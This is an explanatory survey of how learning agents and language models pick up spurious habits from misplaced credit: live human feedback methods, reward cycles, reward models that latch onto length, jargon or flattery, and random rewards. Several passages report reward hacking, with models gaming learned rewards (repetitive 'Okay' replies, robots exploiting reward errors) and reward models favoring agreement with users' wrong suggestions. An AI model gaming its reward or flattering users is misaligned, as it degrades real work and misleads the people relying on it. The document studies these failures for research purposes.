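In a follow-up, *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) tested the remedy that Ubisoft had only asserted, though against policy confounding rather than shared rewards. He first compared training on the total reward that follows an action with training on the action's advantage, which is that total minus the average for the agent's situation. The table shows his calculations for Key2Door, where an agent near the door responds only to its location. Moving toward the door earns a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't.

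| Chance that the agent picks the best action | Visits on which it has the key | Advantage of moving to the door with the key | Advantage of moving to the door without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If training uses the total reward, moving to the door gets full credit when the agent has the key and no penalty when it doesn't, so training does little to make the agent check for the key. If training uses the advantage, the usual success has almost no effect, while the rare mistake has a large one. In Suau's experiments, agents trained on advantages did well off their usual routes in all three gridworlds, while those trained on total rewards did badly.

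The table may also explain why random actions failed in Key2Door. Suau's version has only two possible actions, so an otherwise perfect agent that acts randomly 20 percent of the time still makes the best move 90 percent of the time, and it has the key on 99.9 percent of its visits to the door area.

At that rate, a batch must include about 1,000 such visits to contain, on average, one without the key. A large batch can correct a habit only if it includes experiences that contradict the habit. Larger batches helped agents trained on total rewards in Key2Door and in a third gridworld, Diversion, but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

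Many versions of PPO also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. In Key2Door, this rescaling undid the benefit of using advantages, and Suau suspects this is why PPO did badly in the 2023 experiments. He does not claim that his results apply to more complex environments.

### Misleading cues and shared rewards in newer agents

Most of these game-playing agents used small neural networks and learned from scratch. More recent experiments show that language models can also learn to rely on irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model that could search the web and run Python code on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. In one version of the training set, every factual question came with a label that looked like a reference to a web index.

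Yang and colleagues then gave the model new math problems with and without the label. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it searched the web 0.9 percent of the time without the label and 40.1 percent of the time with it. Its accuracy hardly changed (84.4 percent without the label, 83.0 percent with it), so a reward for correct answers would have done little to discourage the searches. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, reduced accuracy on the same problems more, from 93.4 to 81.6 percent.

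The experimenters deliberately introduced this correlation, whereas the agents in the maze created theirs by settling on a route. The problem is otherwise similar, since searching did help with factual questions and only the cue was irrelevant. Yang and colleagues also varied how consistently the formatting instruction accompanied questions that called for a search. The instruction caused many needless searches at 80 percent and above, but almost none at 70 percent or below.

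Cues that suggested programming, such as a line from a Python script, did not make the model run needless code. Yang and colleagues point out that the model improved at the factual questions during training but barely improved at the math problems, so it may never have learned a strong habit of using Python that a cue could trigger. They trained only one model per condition, so small differences between the cues may be due to chance.

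A direct penalty worked better than relying on a reward for the final answer. When the model lost 0.5 points for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary, the cue-driven searches almost disappeared and accuracy did not fall. An outcome reward includes no such penalty. *RAGEN* (2025) describes a language model that earned an outcome reward in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, after making incoherent plans such as "pushing the target". *C3* (2026) reports that training on whole episodes can keep giving positive credit to undesirable behavior even as that behavior becomes rarer.

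Teams of language models often share one reward, so they raise the same question as the Roller Champions agents. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs in which one agent plans a solution and the other carries out the steps. After training, the second agent often left its steps blank or copied the planner, and the pair's score on a math test fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

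Zhang and colleagues trace much of the partner's idleness to the training formula rather than to accidental reinforcement from the planner's successes. The formula divides the signal from each solution by its number of turns, so each turn in a correct two-turn solution counts twice as much as each turn in a correct four-turn solution. Solutions with an idle partner tend to be shorter, so training favors them. A larger batch would not remove this bias. Removing the division reduced the idleness but did not eliminate it.

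Another approach is to estimate what each agent contributed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with what it would have been without a given agent, and rewards that agent accordingly. This often improved the performance of two-agent teams on math problems, but the gains varied between models and tests.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) kept the shared reward, much as Ubisoft had. They trained teams of up to nine agents, all running on the same language model, and gave every agent the same advantage regardless of its contribution. During training they increased the batch from 200 groups of attempts to as many as 900. The teams' average score on 16 tests rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent, so agents can learn from a shared reward without individual credit. It is unclear how much the larger batch contributed,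 because the time limit and the mix of tasks also changed during the run.

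## Agents taught live by a person

The game-playing agents described so far received their rewards from a program. A person can also train an agent by watching it act and pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad", which is the closest artificial equivalent to training an animal. The feedback depends on what the agent does, but as in dog training, it usually arrives late, and by then a fast agent may have made several more choices.

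### Predicting the trainer's judgment

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent learns to predict how the trainer will judge each action and takes the one it expects the trainer to judge best, rather than trying to collect as much praise as possible over time. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it, so the agent does not need to work them out.

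If the trainer has pressed a key since the last step, the agent compares that feedback with what it predicted for its recent behavior, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or already be satisfied.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two games. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could judge each placement before the next. Nine people trained agents, which cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. Most other methods had barely begun to clear lines by then, although the best eventually cleared hundreds of thousands. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action before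 the next.

For such games, TAMER assumes that each press refers to a single recent action, but it does not know which one. It therefore divides the credit. If an action began s seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it, its share is

c = ∫ₑˢ f(x) dx,

where f is an assumed distribution of human reaction times. The integral is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action, so the shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, because they assumed that nobody reacts faster than that. For Mountain Car they spread it evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

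Suppose a trainer likes what the car is doing and presses "good" half a second later, just as an action ends. The table shows how the credit is divided with and without the correction.

| When the action took place | Credit without the correction | Credit with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0% | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0% | 37.5% |
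| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before (the one the trainer liked) | 0% | 37.5% |

If "good" counts as 1, all predictions start at zero and the learning rate is 0.2, the press raises the prediction for the intended action by 0.075. Without the correction, the press raises the prediction for the latest action by 0.2 and doesn't change the one for the intended action.

The correction is partial, since 62.5 percent of the credit still goes to two other actions. If those actions vary from one press to the next, the intended one will gradually accumulate more credit than the others. But if the car always does the same thing right after the action that the trainer likes, both get the same credit, much as a rat's habitual movement during a delay can share the credit for its food. The error matters less if the agent does one thing for a long time. If a car accelerates to the right for two seconds, it will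 usually still be doing so when the trainer presses half a second late.

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. On average, these agents did better than a standard learning program for the first five attempts and about as well after that. Knox and Stone did not train any agents without the correction, so their results do not show how much it helped.

### Experiments with late feedback

A later version, Deep TAMER, uses a deep neural network to learn from screen images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and six of the agents bowled better than their trainers.

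TAMER divides each press among recent actions, whereas Deep TAMER treats the press as a separate label for every one of them. For each action a in situation s, training reduces the weighted error

w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where h is the press, Ĥ is the predicted feedback and w is a weight calculated with the same kind of integral as before. In the Bowling study, the weights were equal for everything between 0.28 and 4 seconds before the press. The agent made about 20 choices a second, so one press of "good" raised the predicted feedback for about 74 choices, most of them irrelevant. Only repetition could separate the useful ones from the rest.

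Warnell and colleagues also had eight people train agents with a steeper delay curve, suggested in the original TAMER work, which gives most of the credit to the last second or so before the key press. These agents scored lower, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell and so pressed the key two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The even window gives 54 percent of the credit to the period two to four seconds before the key press, while the steeper curve gives it only about 1 percent.

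The steeper curve favored accidental reinforcement. A player can spin the ball only once, so much of the misplaced credit must have gone to choices that no longer affected anything. The agents could have learned to keep moving the controls while the ball rolled without lowering their scores. Warnell and colleagues report only scores, so such a habit would not show up in their results. Their groups were also small and consisted of different people.

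Simulated trainers allow a more controlled comparison. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) trained an agent in an 8×8 maze with and without delayed feedback. A program gave the agent +1 when it moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In the delayed version, 30 percent of the signals arrived immediately, 60 percent one step late and 10 percent two steps late. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

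One agent simply added this feedback to the maze's own reward. Without delay, it did better than an agent that received no feedback. With delay, it did about the same, so the mistiming cancelled the benefit of the feedback but did not clearly harm the agent. Arakawa and colleagues' method allowed for delays of up to two steps and did better with delayed feedback, although it assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. It also differed from the simpler agent in other ways, such as relying less on the feedback as training went on, so the allowance for delay may not explain all of the improvement. The maze had its own reward for reaching the goal and a small penalty for each step, which would have discouraged useless detours.

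In a demonstration reported without scores, Arakawa and colleagues also had a real person train a small robot car through facial expressions. The software confused positive and negative expressions about 15 percent of the time, but the car still learned to get through a maze. Reversing 15 percent of the signals lowers the contingency between good moves and praise from 1 to 0.7, which is still a strong signal to learn from.

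More recent work has looked at people who take over the controls from an agent. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, first examined an agent that imitates what an expert does during each takeover. They used a simulated human body and a simulated expert, and gave the agent the same amount of data at each length of delay. It scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. If an expert takes the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the agent learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road. It learns something less useful, but it doesn't credit the wrong action.

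Misplaced credit was more likely in their driving tests, which used human experts. An older method, EIL, treats the moments just before the expert takes over as bad and earlier ones as good. On a simulated highway, the agent trained with EIL drove faster than almost any other, but it crashed or left the road every time, after about 130 units of distance. An agent that only imitated the experts averaged 510 units. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the experts reacted late, so EIL counted some of the mistakes that led to a takeover as good driving.

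The researchers' own method asks the expert to rate on a four-point scale how late each takeover was. It reached 928 units, or 706 with rougher ratings. However, they did not test EIL on the highway with prompt takeovers, and at a simulated roundabout and intersection it did about as well as imitation. In any case, driving too fast is not superstitious, because it affects whether the car crashes.

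Robot agents can also attribute failures to the wrong cause when no person is training them live. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes agents that revise their own policies after a failure. In a tool-hanging task, an agent that got feedback only once per episode repeatedly attributed its failures to the final reaching movement and kept changing that part. It succeeded in only 7 percent of new tests. Agents traced failures to earlier steps when they received feedback on each meaningful skill.

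None of these studies shows a stable, useless habit caused by mistimed feedback, but they mostly measured scores or success rates, so they could have missed a harmless one. Such a habit might form under TAMER's rules. If all predictions start at zero and a stray "good" is credited to a useless action, that action becomes the agent's first choice in that situation. The predictions don't change when the trainer is silent, so the habit does not extinguish as a pigeon's would.

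The trainer is the main safeguard against superstitious behavior. Knox and Stone explain that a trainer can keep punishing an unwanted action until the agent expects better feedback from another one. The clock in Skinner's experiment could not do this. But a trainer may not bother to punish a harmless movement and may even reward it along with the useful behavior around it.

### Feedback that depends on progress

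Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

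Participants praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the green squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") around this finding. It treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage over the agent's usual behavior in the same situation. Positive feedback makes the action more probable, and negative feedback makes it less so. Once the agent always takes the best action, that action is its usual behavior and has zero advantage, so the trainer can stop praising it without making it less probable.

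Training a wheeled robot showed how COACH differs from TAMER. Using TAMER, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot stayed still, as intended. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. If TAMER predicted feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for moving, a single reward of 1 for staying would have lowered the first prediction, eventually below the second. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely, so praise given at the wrong moment always strengthens whichever action gets the credit, as in the drift model.

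COACH allows for the trainer's delay by matching feedback with an earlier action. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the program gave the most credit to the one six steps back, about 0.2 seconds before the trainer pressed the button. Credit for actions before that shrank by 5 percent per step. If the trainer pressed the button half a second late, the intended action would still get about 63 percent of the maximum credit.

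The trainer could also give a stronger reward, worth 4 points instead of 1, whose credit for earlier actions took almost four minutes to fall by half. This reward therefore strengthened nearly everything the robot had done in a short training session, including incidental behavior. The trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then gave the stronger reward for the whole sequence. The robot learned this and four other behaviors in less than two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the method worked, and the researchers did not compare different delay settings. *Deep COACH*, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), extends the method to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

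### Positive reward cycles

Well-timed praise can also teach the wrong behavior. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, imagine an owner who gives a dog a biscuit whenever it moves along a path toward the house. A dog that takes each biscuit as a sign that it is going the right way will end up indoors, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible will run back and forth on the path and never go in. Running back and forth this way is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward.

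The simulated trainer in Arakawa and colleagues' maze could not create such a cycle, because it punished each step away from the goal as much as it rewarded each step toward it. People balance rewards and punishments less evenly. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Responses ranged from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's feedback for a six-step loop that followed the path and returned through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20.

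In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. They reduced their rewards as the dog improved, but 24 of them still gave a net reward when it walked the loop on the last day. The dogs' movements followed a script in both experiments, so no learner exploited the loops.

Whether a real learner would do so depends largely on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step the learner waits. At 0 only the next reward counts, and at 1 all future rewards count equally. If a loop brings +0.5 for each of four steps and −0.5 for each of the next two, repeating it forever with a discount factor of 0.99 is worth about 17. Six steps to the door, each with the maximum reward of 1, would be worth less than 6, so the dog does better by staying outside. With a discount factor of 1, the loop's value has no limit.

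In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) used models of the feedback from 19 Mountain Car trainers as rewards for learning agents. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models, and all five went in circles.

The original trainers had worked with TAMER, which ignores future rewards, and might have given different feedback to an agent that valued future rewards. Knox and Stone therefore had people give live training in a small grid world to agents with discount factors from 0 to 1. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained. The agents reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose, and 86.6 percent of the trainers created positive cycles. Most trainers whose agents had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise,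 apparently trying to adapt.

An agent that goes around in circles for praise is not behaving superstitiously, though it may look like one of Skinner's pigeons. The circling earns praise that the agent would not get if it went to the goal and ended the task, so the contingency between circling and praise is positive, as with the dog that barks for biscuits. Correcting for the trainer's reaction time would not stop the circling, and might make the loop easier for the agent to find.

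TAMER uses only the trainer's next judgment, so it doesn't add up the future praise that makes the loop attractive. However, the trainer has to guide the agent's behavior in detail. Knox and Stone found another remedy. They sent the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and treated the whole session as one continuous task. Reaching the goal then no longer cut off future praise, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99 generally learned the task.

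An agent that ignores future rewards can still fail to learn the intended behavior. In the first of the two virtual-dog experiments, Ho and colleagues identified a group of 17 people who tended to reward any step that kept the dog on the path, even a step away from the door. A TAMER agent that received equal praise for steps in both directions would have no basis for choosing the direction that led to the house.

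## Reward models learned from human comparisons

A trainer who gives feedback with two buttons can judge only what they have time to watch. Developers of language models more often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of finished answers. This avoids the problem of late feedback, because each choice refers to a whole answer, but the record of a choice doesn't include the reason for it.

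Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers B is

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73 percent, and a lead of 4 gives it 98 percent. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger if the model had scored the loser higher.

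Only the difference between the two answers' scores affects training, so features the answers share have no influence, while any feature that regularly distinguishes winners from losers can get credit. If the comparisons are few or very similar, several features may distinguish the winners equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons does not necessarily narrow the choice.

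### When length and correctness coincide

Suppose a reward model has access to only two features of an answer and scores it as

r = a × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + b × (length in hundreds of words).

A person compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong, and always picks the right one, which is also always 100 words longer. A reward model that adds a points for correctness and b points for the extra 100 words scores the right answer a + b points higher. The model rewards only correctness if a = 4 and b = 0, and only length if a = 0 and b = 4. Both versions give each of the person's choices a probability of 98 percent, as does any other split of the 4 points between a and b.

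Suppose that in two of the 100 pairs the right answer is 100 words shorter. The right answer then scores higher by a + b in 98 pairs and by a − b in the other two. If training starts with both weights at zero and takes small steps, the weights rise almost together. When the model gives the right answer a 98 percent probability of being chosen in each of the 98 pairs, a is about 2.26 and b is about 1.74.

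This model ranks all 100 pairs correctly and would do equally well on new pairs of the same kind. But it scores a wrong answer above a right one whenever the wrong one is more than about 130 words longer, a gap that never occurred in training. Training on ten thousand pairs in the same proportions would produce the same weights. Longer training would keep raising a, but b would level off at just under 2, so a long enough wrong answer could still outscore a right one.

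A language model trained on this score can earn more by being right more often or by writing more. Writing more is usually easier.

### Accurate reward models and failing robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with simulated robots. In one task, a jointed arm had to reach a target. In the others, a robot had to bring food on a spoon to a simulated person's mouth or scratch an itch on the person's arm. Each task had a known "true" reward, which a program used in place of human judges to choose the better of two attempts.

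To get attempts of varying quality, the researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They compared every pair among 324 attempts and trained a small neural network, the reward model, on the resulting 52,326 comparisons. A new agent then practiced for a million steps with the network's scores as its only reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of agents trained on the learned reward | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
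|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot moved the spoon toward the mouth, past it and even behind the person's head. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon had approached from the front, so the reward model learned to favor a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, not a smaller distance. If the difference is +10 for a spoon ten centimeters in front of the mouth, it is 0 at the mouth and −10 ten centimeters behind it, so the reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth.

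The reaching arm spun as fast as it could. Speed was slightly correlated with success in the training attempts, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning was much faster than any movement in those attempts, so even a small weight produced a large reward.

Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the problem worse. Irrelevant inputs did in the reaching task, and the agent improved almost in proportion to how many the researchers removed. Removing inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because its reward model had misused an input it needed, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

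Missing information was worse. When the feeding reward model had no data on where the food was, the agent brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. Its success rate was 4.0 percent, compared with 97.3 percent when the model had that data.

Errors in the comparisons also made agents perform much worse, but the damage was hard to notice because the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. In one version the program reversed 10 percent of the choices at random, and in others it imitated human failings, such as giving too little weight to the early part of an attempt. Some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse agents than others that were trained on less data and scored 98.5 percent.

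More comparisons helped in some tasks. When the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7 to 60.3 percent, but success at scratching rose only from 0 to 1.3 percent. Scratching required a combination of contact, movement and limited force, and the reward model did not learn this combination until the researchers supplied a ready-made signal for a completed scratch. In a simulated running task, where the true reward depended mainly on forward speed, the larger sets of comparisons were enough to train a roughly correct reward model.

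### Lists, jargon and agreement with the user

Reward models for language models have the same weakness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature, such as length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the scores of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers per feature. On the pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

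All four models had learned from the same public collection of comparisons, so Bharadwaj and colleagues could check where these biases might have come from. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had picked it 54.4 percent of the time, and for lists the figure was 65.5 percent. The reward models seem to have turned mild tendencies into strong ones. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model.

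Agreement with the user is a more serious problem, because reward models can favor it over the truth. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model scored the right answer highest. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt, the models favored that answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

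The same experiments showed that a bias can reverse. The oldest of the five models favored long-winded solutions to math problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, were biased against length and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

### Which learner made the mistake

In these cases, the trained agent's behavior does affect its reward, so the agent is not superstitious, even though it persists in doing something useless. In the feeding task, the learned reward averaged 277 for the agent's own behavior and 124 for that of a competent feeder. The agent's true reward was −27, and the competent feeder's was 129. The agent had correctly found what earned reward, like the dog that barks for biscuits. The error was in the reward model, which had learned to reward something that merely accompanied success.

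Language models trained this way also earn higher rewards while their work gets worse. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model to reply to counseling patients and another to write stories, each with a reward model based on human preferences. The scores from the reward models kept rising, but on separate tests the counseling model's score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the story model's fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60 percent of the counseling replies started with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

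A habit can spread during training even if the reward model does not favor it. "Okay" could have appeared by chance in replies that scored well for other reasons. Scoring the same replies with and without "okay", much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with lists and jargon, would show whether the reward model favors the word.

Baldo and colleagues also found repeated patterns in the models' written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. They suggest that patterns rewarded in the answers carry over to the reasoning, since the reasoning shapes the answer that follows. Some of these patterns may help earn the reward indirectly, but others may be accidental. So the agent can also be superstitious, even if the reward model causes most of the problem.

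The reward model's own mistake only loosely resembles accidental reinforcement. The model is fitted to a fixed record of choices, so no reward strengthens its behavior. The link between length and correctness is also systematic, so if longer answers are right in 98 of every 100 pairs, they will still be right that often in a million. It resembles the mistake of the maze agents that always took the same route, and so never learned that their location was an unreliable cue, more than the mistake of a pigeon fed on a timer regardless of what it does.

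Sometimes a reward model has correctly learned the judges' taste, but that taste differs from what the developer wants. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated list formatting, the reward models' scores favored it about as much as people did. For a developer who wants fewer lists, the reward is misspecified even though the model learned it correctly.

### Comparisons that break the coincidence

If the agent is responding correctly to a faulty reward, the comparisons or the scores have to change, because averaging over more answers will not help.

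More comparisons of the same kind are not enough to stop a model from learning a coincidence. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simplified model of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the language model itself learns the coincidence. The proof assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features and that training changes it only slightly. Under these assumptions, an irrelevant feature generally keeps some weight, even with unlimited data, if preferred responses have more of it on average or if it is correlated with real quality.

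Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant ways, and picks the "winner" of each pair at random. In the example above, such a pair could be two correct answers, one of them 100 words longer. With b at 1.74, the model gives the longer answer an 85 percent chance of winning. b therefore rises in proportion to 0.15 if the longer answer wins, and falls in proportion to 0.85 if the shorter one wins. On average b falls until it reaches zero, where the two changes cancel. The tie doesn't change the weight on correctness, because both answers are correct. When b is 1.74, one tie lowers it on average about 20 times as much as one of the usual pairs raises it.

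Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as lobby size and number of employees did not, but in training they almost always favored the better hotel.

| Test | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details favor the better hotel, as in training | 92% | 92% |
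| Irrelevant details no longer predict the better hotel | 74% | 83% |
| Irrelevant details favor the worse hotel | 64% | 87% |

*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), reduced the number of ties needed. It first trained a model without ties, then chose the pairs of equally good answers that this model scored most unequally. In a similar hotel task with the irrelevant details reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 chosen at random. In another task, safe answers usually had more emojis than unsafe ones during training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4 percent with selected ties and 59.3 percent with random ones.

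In both tasks, the researchers knew which features were irrelevant, so they could construct suitable ties. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. This limits the method, as commenters discussed under the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. If the judge can assess only how good an answer looks on careful inspection, ties can remove the model's weight on what looks good at a glance, but they cannot make the model more accurate than the judge's careful assessment.

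Ties have an advantage over remedies that penalize a feature because their effect stops when the feature's weight reaches zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained reward models on extra comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The models had not been overvaluing these two features, so the extra training overcorrected.

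Another approach is to edit the reward model directly. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to response length and removed it, which reduced the length bias and barely changed overall accuracy. The same method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

Even when a penalty successfully reduces one feature, the agent may shift to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model and subtracted points for longer answers. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the penalty, training had left both at about their original levels.

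Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot in general distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved. *BiasReducer* (2026), another method of editing reward models, raised the scores of five models by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks, but the proof limits what one can conclude from such results. To find out whether an edit works, developers have to train an agent on the edited model, or at least use the model to select answers, and then check the answers for correctness and several possible biases.

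New comparisons of the agent's latest behavior would include the spoon behind the head, but collecting them did not fix the problem in a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues. After 50 rounds of new comparisons and further training, the reward model's test error stayed very low, and the agent still performed poorly. Baldo and colleagues also retrained their reward model on the habits they had discovered, and the new version did not prevent the problem.

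They had more success with penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, a second language model read a sample of scored answers and listed suspicious patterns in the ones that training was about to reinforce. A third model then checked each answer and subtracted half a point for every listed pattern it found. The final test scores were 3.80 instead of 3.37 for counseling and 60.5 instead of 54.8 for stories. But the method only works against habits that the second model has detected. Replies starting with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered them.

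## Language models rewarded at random

When a coin toss decides the reward, the reward doesn't depend on the language model's answer at all, just as Skinner's pigeons received food on a timer regardless of what they did. A reward model's scores still depend on what an answer contains, although it may overrate length or jargon.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with random rewards. The model wrote 16 answers to each training problem, and each answer scored 1 or 0 with equal probability. After 300 training steps, its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

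Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70, 30 or 0.1 percent instead of 50, though at different speeds. It did not change when the chance was zero. At 0.1 percent, about 98 of every 100 groups of answers contain no reward and so have no effect on the model.

Most other models did not respond this way. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with some other faulty rewards, including points for wrong answers, but not with random ones. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on newer problems. Random rewards raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the model's release, the faulty rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

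### More of an existing habit

Before training, 65.0 percent of the model's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. For a question about the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the program's output (10.8166...) and finished with the correct answer, 3√13. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent.

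If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this change in the mix would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5 percent, accounting for roughly half of the gain. This estimate is rough because the model may have been leaving out code on problems that were harder anyway. In a more direct test that required no training, Shao and colleagues made the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its accuracy rose to 64.4 percent. Some of the remaining gain may come from less repetition. The Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat themselves, and a reward just for avoiding repetition also improved their scores.

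Writing code does not help every model. One version of OLMo already wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but those answers were right only 21 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for its answers without code. Strengthening the habit would have made the model less accurate. Answers with and without code had the same chance of being rewarded by the coin toss, so the growing habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also superstitious, even though it happened to raise accuracy.

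### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

In GRPO, the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the answer's score, and r̄ and s are the group's average and standard deviation. Even when the scores differ, the advantages in a group add up to zero:

A₁ + ... + A_G = (r₁ + ... + r_G − G r̄) / s = 0.

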